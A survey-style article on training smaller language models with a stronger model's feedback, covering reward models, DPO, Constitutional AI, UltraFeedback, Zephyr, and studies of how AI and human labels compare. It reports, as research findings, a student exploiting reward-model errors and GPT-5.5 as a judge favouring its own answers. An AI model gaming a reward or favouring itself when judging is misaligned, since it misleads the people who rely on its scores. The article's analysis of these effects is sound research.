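# Training smaller models on a stronger model's feedback: how the amount and quality of AI preferences and critiques affect results

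## How a stronger model's judgements become training data

Training on AI feedback is a way to improve a language model (the student) by having another model, usually a stronger one, judge answers in place of human raters. The student has already gone through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Neither stage trains it on which of two plausible answers people would prefer. Human annotators provide that information in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while a model provides it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

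Developers replace human feedback with AI feedback mainly because of cost. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that using human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and treats a contract of about half a million as small. Many teams new to the field therefore skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

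### The forms feedback can take

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, names Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and adds that political positions can change. The human annotator chose GPT-4's answer. Suppose a stronger model reads the same two answers in place of the annotator.

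The stronger model could return only a preference, for example that the Ramaphosa answer is better. The prompt, the two answers and that verdict make up a preference pair, with one answer marked preferred and the other rejected. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other, and that a student model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

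A model's judgement can be recorded as a probability, which carries more information than a verdict. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ask a model to choose answer 1 or answer 2, take the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", and normalise them to sum to one. The order of the answers can affect the result, especially with small models, so they run every pair in both orders and average the results. If the Ramaphosa answer gets 0.95 in one order and 0.75 in the other, its label is 0.85.

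The stronger model could also score each answer separately, giving Zuma 2 out of 10 and Ramaphosa 9. Pairing a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one turns these scores into a preference pair. Or the model could write a critique, noting that Zuma left office in 2018 and that the answer doesn't indicate how old its information is. Unlike a score, a critique can identify what is wrong with an answer. The model could also rewrite the bad answer, and the student could learn from the corrected text. Each labelled pair, score or critique is one feedback instance, and a single prompt can yield a dozen of them, so the reported size of a feedback dataset depends a good deal on what its makers chose to count.

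### Who does what

A strong model can play four roles in this process: a teacher writes answers for the student to copy, a judge picks the better answer or scores answers, a critic writes critiques, and an evaluator measures the student's performance after training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) also separates teacher, judge and evaluator, but calls the judge the "critic".

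One model can have several roles. In some of the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote answers for fine-tuning, labelled pairs and then evaluated the trained students. They deliberately matched the judge and the evaluator, including the wording of the prompt, so that training and evaluation would reward the same things. This makes the experiment clean, but the final score reflects how closely a student follows GPT-4's preferences, and a different evaluator might rank the same students differently. The judge also doesn't have to be larger than the student. Lee and colleagues also trained a student with a judge of the same size, and in one experiment the judge was the same checkpoint the student started from.

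### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

The oldest way to train a student on a judge's preferences uses a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. After SFT, the student writes two answers to each of many prompts, and the judge labels the pairs. Researchers then replace the token-predicting layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, and train this reward model on the labelled pairs. Finally, the student writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the student to make high-scoring answers more probable.

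Training the reward model requires some link between scores, which nobody observes, and preferences, which the judge supplies. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

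Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1, the implied probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, which is why, as Liu and colleagues note, pairs can be used to learn only differences in reward, here between answers to the same prompt.

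A judge's probability can also be used as a label in the same scheme. Lee and colleagues train the reward model to match the judge's full distribution, so a label of 0.6 moves the two scores about 0.4 apart and no further, whereas a hard label would keep widening the gap indefinitely.

The reinforcement-learning step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

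where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student as it stood after SFT (the reference model), and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution over answers has moved from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the student can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well, because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it saw in training. Even with the penalty, Lee and colleagues describe the reward model going "stale": it learned from the student's early answers, and the student's later answers look less and less like them. Training a new reward model every so often cures this, slowly.

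### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward function $r$, the student that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that relation for the reward gives

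$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\rho(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The log-ratio $\rho(x,y)$ compares the student's probability for a whole answer with the reference's. It is positive if the student's probability is higher and negative if it is lower. The term $Z(x)$, which would be ruinously expensive to compute, depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss in the student's own probabilities:

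$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x,y_w) - \rho(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Training needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the student and two from the reference, without the student having to generate any text.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The student is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the student and reference were identical.

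If the judge had marked the wrong answer as preferred, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss would rise to about 0.85. The update would also reverse direction, making the better answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each update is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus the margin, so the update from a mislabelled pair grows as the student improves.

| Student's true margin for the better answer | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Update weight, correct label | Update weight, flipped label |
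|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

DPO gives most weight to the pairs that the student seems to rank wrongly, and its formula treats a labelling mistake the same way as a mistake by the student. At the start of training, a correctly labelled pair and a copy with its label flipped cancel exactly. Once the student ranks the two answers correctly by a wide margin, the flipped copy has about twenty times as much effect as the correct one. Removing the weighting doesn't solve the problem, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it can make the student's output degenerate.

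DPO can run with very little data and compute. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used it to train a 0.6-billion-parameter student on 89 model-labelled pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, in four and a half minutes of GPU time.

### The judge's score as the reward

A third method, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, uses reinforcement learning without a separate reward model. The student writes an answer and the judge immediately rates it from 1 to 10. They average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, so probabilities of 0.2 on a 7, 0.5 on an 8 and 0.3 on a 9 give a score of 8.1. They then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. The ratings don't become outdated as the student changes, because the judge never depended on the student's early answers. On a summarisation task, human annotators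 preferred the resulting student to the SFT model 74% of the time, and preferred it 60% of the time to a student whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same small size.

Using a language model as the judge requires a call to it for every answer the student writes during training. Each call takes more compute if the judge reasons before it decides, as most judges in this role now do. A judge that reasons this way is called a generative reward model, to distinguish it from a scalar one, which outputs only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, justifies the choice on the ground that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so leave the student fewer errors to exploit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models were more accurate at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little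 up to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A scalar model may therefore still be the better choice for a team that can run only a small judge.

### From Constitutional AI to Zephyr

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term RLAIF. The team at Anthropic wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests, and they replaced human labels for harmfulness with 16 short written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then critiqued each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, up to four times. The team used the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones, as data for SFT. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge chose the less harmful one according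 to another random principle, which produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The team combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on all of them, and ran reinforcement learning against it.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new models, because crowdworkers in the tests were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones. The older human labels were collected before that instruction was introduced and had probably rewarded evasion.

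Bai and colleagues also found that when the judge answered immediately, its probabilities were much better training targets than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40 and 60% gave better results than leaving them unchanged, and without this limit the student learned to give more extreme answers. Too much training also made some students lecture users harshly or add stock phrases of reassurance to most of their replies.

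Constitutional AI was used inside one company, but AI feedback became available to everyone else through a dataset called *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains 63,967 prompts from six public sources, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written standard for each grade, saw all four answers to a prompt together, and gave a reason for every score. Under a separate prompt, it acted as a tutor and wrote a critique of each answer. The scores yield 340,025 preference pairs, a little over five per prompt. The paper's figure of more than a million pieces of feedback is correct if each of the four scores is counted separately, but they all come from about 64,000 prompts.

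In *Zephyr*, a small team (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest mean score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring answer, to keep the pairs varied and make the task harder. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times the size that was trained on a large amount of human feedback.

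A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the steps separately, with one pass over each dataset. SFT alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and SFT followed by DPO scored 7.00. DPO without SFT scored 4.76, because the student had never learned the format of a conversation. A second round of SFT, on UltraFeedback's best answers, lowered the SFT-only score to 6.19. Tunstall and colleagues report a large gain from DPO on both their chat benchmarks. This is fair for MT-Bench but not for AlpacaEval, where the change from 85.65% to 86.07% is too small to detect given a standard error of about 1.2 points.

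### AI feedback in current recipes

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the best-known commercial models. Developers of open models publish more detail, and their training recipes from the past year rely on AI judgement almost everywhere a program cannot check the answer.

Some developers still follow the Zephyr pattern. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, used a leading commercial model to judge answers and supply the preferred ones for DPO. Olmo 3, a fully open model, combines judged and unjudged pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data includes 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations, and another 125,000 pairs that no model judged. In the unjudged pairs, the answer from a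 32-billion-parameter model was labelled as preferred and the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. *Olmo 3* (2025) justifies this by arguing that the gap between two answers matters more than the quality of either.

The larger projects have moved towards using judges as a direct source of reward. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores and ranks them. It does this for every pair of the student's answers to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for sixteen answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) needs fewer comparisons because its judge compares each answer with one fixed answer from another open model, Gemma 4. The reward is the average of the judge's scores on several criteria. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, verifies answers in mathematics and science, and automatic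 tests check code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest by abandoning scalar reward models and having the student judge its own answers against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the student's judging and answering together.

People are still involved in the process. Nvidia trained its 235-billion-parameter judge mainly on human preference data, and DeepSeek reports using a small and varied set of human annotations. In both companies' newest recipes, the judgements help train specialist models first, and the final student then learns from those specialists token by token.

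### How researchers measure the result

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers one model's answer to another's. A rate of 50% means the two models are level, and ties usually count as half a win. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators, while AlpacaEval uses a model to compare the student's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The 0.6-billion-parameter student that trained on 89 pairs won 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4, for a win rate of 83%. With only 24 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval ran from 71% to 94%. A win rate is meaningful only for a particular opponent and evaluator. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 as an evaluator favours long answers, even incorrect ones, and also favours models that learned from GPT-4, as Zephyr did.

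A second measure tests the reward model or judge before any student learns from it. Researchers take pairs of answers with a trusted label and count how often the model scores the right answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets, and one also trained on human-labelled data reached 71.0%. RewardBench, the standard test of this kind, has 2,985 items from 23 sources in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *ConsistRM* (2026) also uses JudgeBench with a stricter rule, under which a judge earns credit only if it picks the right answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

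High accuracy on such tests does not guarantee a good student. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared students of off-the-shelf judges with students of specially trained judges, all with 4 billion parameters. Students of the specially trained judges peaked higher. But among judges that reasoned before deciding, the trained judge's student rose to an Elo rating of 803 (a scale built from head-to-head comparisons) and then fell to 501, below the 542 that the off-the-shelf judge's student had by then. In a separate experiment with successive versions of one judge, the version that was most accurate on fixed tests did not produce the best student.

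Task benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so they need no judge. They catch losses that a preference test can miss, and they make it harder to overestimate gains. Zephyr beat the larger Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench but scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, with 61.4 against 69.8.

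## Do AI preference labels work as well as human ones?

For everyday tasks, such as summarising a post or answering a question helpfully, students trained on AI labels are about as good as students trained on the same number of human labels. This finding has held up reasonably well since 2023, though few experiments have tested it directly. It is much less certain in medicine, fiction and advertising, where current AI judges still differ from the people whose preferences matter.

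AI and human labels can be compared in two ways. The first is to measure agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI judge and a human annotator pick the same answer. This measure treats the human label as correct, so it penalizes the judge for being right when the annotator made a mistake. It also ignores confidence, counting a label of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. The second is to compare the student models trained on each kind of label, since a judge's high agreement with humans, like high accuracy on a fixed test, does not guarantee a good student.

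### The founding comparison

Lee and colleagues changed almost nothing but the labels, whereas *Constitutional AI* had replaced human labels for harmlessness while also changing several other parts of the training. They used three existing sets of human comparisons: about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and two sets of more than 40,000 pairs each from conversations with an assistant, one labelled for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the labels that PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, gave to the same pairs. The reward models and the students all came from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model in the same family. Human raters then assessed the students' answers.

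| Human evaluation | Student of AI labels | Student of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over SFT | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate over SFT | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

In a direct comparison, the student trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both students wrote longer summaries than the SFT model (164 and 161 characters against 132), and raters tend to favour length, so Lee and colleagues corrected for it. They fitted a regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for answers of equal length. After this correction, most of the advantage over SFT on summaries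 disappears, but the two students still perform about equally.

The raters saw about 2,000 items across all the comparisons, so a real difference of a few points could have gone undetected. An off-the-shelf language model also helped choose the final version of every student, including those trained on human labels. The experiment replaced each human label with exactly one AI label, so it supports one-for-one substitution but doesn't show whether 80,000 AI labels would beat 40,000 human ones.

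Human labels produced more accurate reward models than AI labels on all three tasks, but did not produce a better student on any of them. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. The figures were 76.0% and 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% and 69.7% for harmlessness. Yet on harmlessness, human raters judged the student trained with AI labels to be clearly safer.

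Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve results. A student whose reward model learned from both kinds of labels beat the SFT model on 71% of summaries, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What raises agreement

The size of the judge made the largest difference. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with human annotators 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the smaller PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS.

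Prompting changed agreement much less. With the largest judge, a plain request to pick the better summary gave 76.1% agreement. Asking it to reason first (chain of thought) raised this to 77.5%, and adding detailed rating instructions like those human annotators receive raised it to 78.0%. For helpfulness, reasoning raised agreement from 67.8% to 69.1%, but only with the plain instructions. Worked examples in the prompt helped with harmlessness, where two of them raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. They lowered agreement elsewhere, with eight examples cutting it from 77.4% to 69.8% on summaries. Sampling sixteen chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement, by up to five points. These models are now several generations old, and the details of the best prompt have probably changed.

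The order of the answers is a more lasting problem. Lee and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L did so on 18% of pairs, nearly always favouring the first answer, and PaLM 2 XS did so on 56%, nearly always favouring the second. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) repeated the check on the same three tasks and found a bias towards the second position. Moving the human-preferred answer from first to second raised agreement with humans from 63.0% to 69.3%. Labelling each pair in only one fixed order can therefore raise or lower agreement by several points.

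### Why the smallest judge still worked

When Lee and colleagues trained a student on PaLM 2 XS's labels, human raters preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, even though PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. For a student trained on the largest judge's labels, the rate was 71%, and the difference between the two students was not statistically significant.

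Averaging over both orders probably explains part of this. Suppose the small judge gives an answer a probability of 0.30 when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes second. The average is 0.525, and a reward model trained on that label learns to score the two answers only 0.1 apart. If the judge favours the same answer in both orders and the average is 0.85, the target gap is 1.7. Pairs on which the judge responds mainly to position therefore have little influence on training, but they count in full when researchers compute agreement.

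PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs. If it did no better than chance on those, it must have been right on about 79% of the others to reach 62.7% overall. The same rough calculation gives 84% for PaLM 2 L. The two judges may therefore have been only about five points apart on these other pairs, which carry the most weight in training.

A reward model can also average out random mistakes in the labels it is trained on. The one trained on the small judge's labels matched held-out human preferences 66.4% of the time, more often than the judge itself did. The one trained on the large judge's labels matched them 74.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for its judge, so the reward models' test seems to have been harder than the judges'.

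The small judge's student also did well partly because the SFT model was easy to beat, and longer summaries helped considerably. After the length correction, the students of the large and small judges each beat SFT 59% of the time. The measurements were also noisy. A student trained with the same large judge and prompt scored 71% in one round of human evaluation and 67% in another. A win rate over a weak baseline is a crude way to compare judges, and Lee and colleagues report no direct comparison between the two students.

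They report one comparison between labels of different quality, all from the large judge. They trained one student on labels with 76.1% agreement and another on labels with 78.0%. Raters preferred the second student 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. This suggests that agreement matters, but the first student's reward model was more accurate on human preferences, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Two students are also too few to establish a general rule.

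### Does a judge agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Lee and colleagues compare their judge's 78.0% agreement with human annotators to an earlier estimate that annotators agree with each other on 73 to 77% of pairs in the same summary dataset. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judge was tested only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, and people would also agree more often on those. The helpfulness and harmlessness data had no such filter. The best agreement there was 69.1% and 72.1%, respectively, with no human figure for comparison.

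Newer judges may do a little better. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 on 40 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and each matched 75% of the human labels. With so few pairs, the true figure could be between about 60% and 86%.

Many recent studies also make the judge look better by comparing it with a majority vote while comparing people with one another individually. If annotators each pick the better answer 85% of the time, independently, two of them will agree on 74.5% of pairs of answers. A judge of the same ability will match a majority of three on about 81%, because voting removes some individual mistakes, so it would look superhuman despite being no better than a single annotator. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a result of this kind and warns against taking it at face value.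 In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), the judge matched the human majority 72% of the time while pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, and some of that gap must come from the voting.

In fairer tests, good AI judges still agree with human annotators about as well as a single person does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also left out one annotator at a time and compared how well that person and the judge matched the remaining annotators. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with individual experts on only ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an expert 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between two experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items with three human annotations each. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People averaged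 0.80 with one another, and 27 models scored within the human range or slightly above it.

### Later comparisons of trained students

Experiments that train students on both kinds of label are much rarer than studies of agreement. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) ran DPO on Zephyr with either human labels or labels from GPT-4 Turbo. The student trained on AI labels scored 6.99 on MT-Bench and the one trained on human labels scored 6.72, slightly below the starting model's 6.75. Three annotators compared the two students on 160 answers and preferred the AI-label student 63 times and the human-label student 46 times, a gap that chance could produce about one time in ten. With IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, the human labels gave the better result. Tuning $\beta$ then raised the human-label DPO student to 7.18, but the team did not tune the AI-label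 student. Scores also barely changed when they reversed half or more of the labels, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between two sets of sensible labels.

In a larger experiment, human labels at first appear to work better. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a 3-billion-parameter student with DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and on the Reddit summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluated the student on 4,000 test prompts for each dataset.

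| Labels used for DPO | Helpful and harmless, win rate over SFT | Summaries, win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The main results compare GPT-4o with corrected human labels. Xu and colleagues made the corrections by training a reward model on all the human labels and flipping every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of them on the dialogue data and 20% on the summaries. GPT-4o matched the uncorrected human labels on summaries and was less than two points behind on dialogue, close to the smallest difference detectable with 4,000 prompts. This is the best later evidence that AI labels match ordinary crowd labels, and it also shows that ordinary crowd labels are a low standard. When the team tried a similar clean-up on GPT-4o mini's labels without human help, accuracy rose by less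 than a point in five rounds, apparently because GPT-4o mini's mistakes were too consistent for a reward model to detect.

In the most recent comparison, AI labels worked less well than human ones, though the study tested only reward models, not language models trained with them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 155,577 pairs already labelled by users of Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. The AI and human labels agreed on 68.1% of the pairs. A small reward model trained on 45,000 human labels predicted Arena users' expert-level votes better than one trained on 110,000 AI labels. Adding the AI labels to the human ones helped only after the researchers learned a separate weight for each pair.

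Driss and colleagues measured how much an AI label is worth relative to a human one, which the earlier work had not done. For predicting votes on the site that supplied the human labels, an AI label was worth less than half as much. Using the same site gave the human labels an advantage. Lee and colleagues saw the same advantage in their reward models, but it disappeared once they trained students. Driss and colleagues trained no students. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt AI labels as a record of what a particular group of people likes, but it does not overturn the finding that AI and human labels produce equally good finished models.

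### Where judges and people part ways

That distinction matters most where preferences are personal or specialised. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of Reddit stories with human preferences. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched 73% of those preferences, while reward models trained on about 44,000 human-labelled pairs reached 78%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 judges averaged 53.9% across several genres of writing, barely above chance. One of these judges, OpenAI's o3, scored 72% on poetry and 22% on scripts.

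Neither newer models nor combining their votes has closed this gap. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people which of two chatbot answers containing adverts they preferred, with ties allowed. The best of eight AI judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched about half the human labels. A majority vote of all eight still did worse than an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. Several of the strongest judges agreed with one another more than with the rest, so their votes were far from independent.

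In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs. Physicians and models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently. Physicians put GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities they rated, while GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when judging.

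Feng and colleagues use Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Gemini scored 0.47, Claude 0.27, GPT-5.5 −0.20 and a panel of all three −0.07. Ignoring ties, Gemini put about 73% of the pairs of systems in the physicians' order and GPT-5.5 only 40%. Four systems give only six pairs to order, and physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy, so some of the mismatch is over trivial differences. OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. Neither point explains why GPT-5.5 ranked its own answers so highly, and a student trained on its labels would learn to write the kind of answer that physicians liked least.

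AI judges do much better when experts spell out what to look for. In *PRBench* (2025), professionals wrote detailed criteria for 101 tasks, and judges and experts marked whether each answer met them. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59). Similarly, in *LEXam* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both passed a formal test of whether they could stand in for legal experts on law exams, based on 50 examples. Checking an answer against stated criteria is easier than knowing what an expert would value in it, but people then have to write the criteria instead of labelling pairs. Feng and colleagues doubt that this is enough for clinical questions, because a fixed list assumes in advance what makes an answer good.

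## Random errors and systematic bias in AI labels

An AI judge may mislabel a pair at random, or because it has a preference that people don't share, such as one for longer answers. Random errors are called label noise, and errors in a consistent direction are called label bias. A larger dataset averages out the noise but reproduces the bias more exactly.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and 20% of the labels flip at random. A is then preferred in only 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, show that DPO on unlimited data would teach the student this weaker preference. The student would still rank this and every other pair correctly, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Bias can move a preference across 50% and so reverse the ranking, and more labels from the same judge would not correct it. Xia, Xia and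 colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use "bias" for any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and people's. That would include the drop from 80% to 68%, which does not change the ranking.

### How much a noisy label is worth

Count a label as +1 if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. If the first answer is slightly better, so that clean labels favour it 52% of the time, the average label is 0.04. When a share $e$ of the labels flips, the average shrinks to $(1-2e) \times 0.04$. The scatter of individual labels hardly changes, because each is still +1 or −1 with nearly even odds. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the weaker signal takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many. Each noisy label therefore carries this share of a clean label's information:

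$$(1-2e)^2$$

| Labels flipped at random | Information per label | Clean pairs that 10,000 noisy pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6,400 |
| 22% | 31% | 3,100 |
| 30% | 16% | 1,600 |
| 40% | 4% | 400 |
| 45% | 1% | 100 |

The 22% row would describe Lee and colleagues' best judge of summaries if every disagreement with the annotators were a random mistake by the judge. But the annotators made some of the mistakes, and some of the judge's were probably not random.

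The formula applies when every label has the same chance of flipping, regardless of the prompt, the answers or the other labels, and when the two answers are close in quality. On a clear pair, where clean labels would agree 90% of the time, 22% noise leaves about 14% of the information instead of 31%, because the flips add variation to labels that varied little before. The formula describes how precisely the labels measure a difference in quality, not the student's win rate.

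Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same factor by another route. For a noise-corrected version of DPO, they prove that the student's error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of parameters the student can adjust. Dividing by $1-2e$ has the same effect as cutting $n$ to $(1-2e)^2 n$. Their proof requires a known flip rate and a simplified student, roughly one in which only the last layer learns.

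### What noise does to a trained student

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested the effect of label errors by adding them deliberately. A 770-million-parameter student wrote pairs of summaries or dialogue answers, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences labelled them. The researchers treated these labels as correct and introduced errors at a chosen rate before training the student with DPO. The same reward model then compared the trained student with its SFT version.

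When label noise was below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

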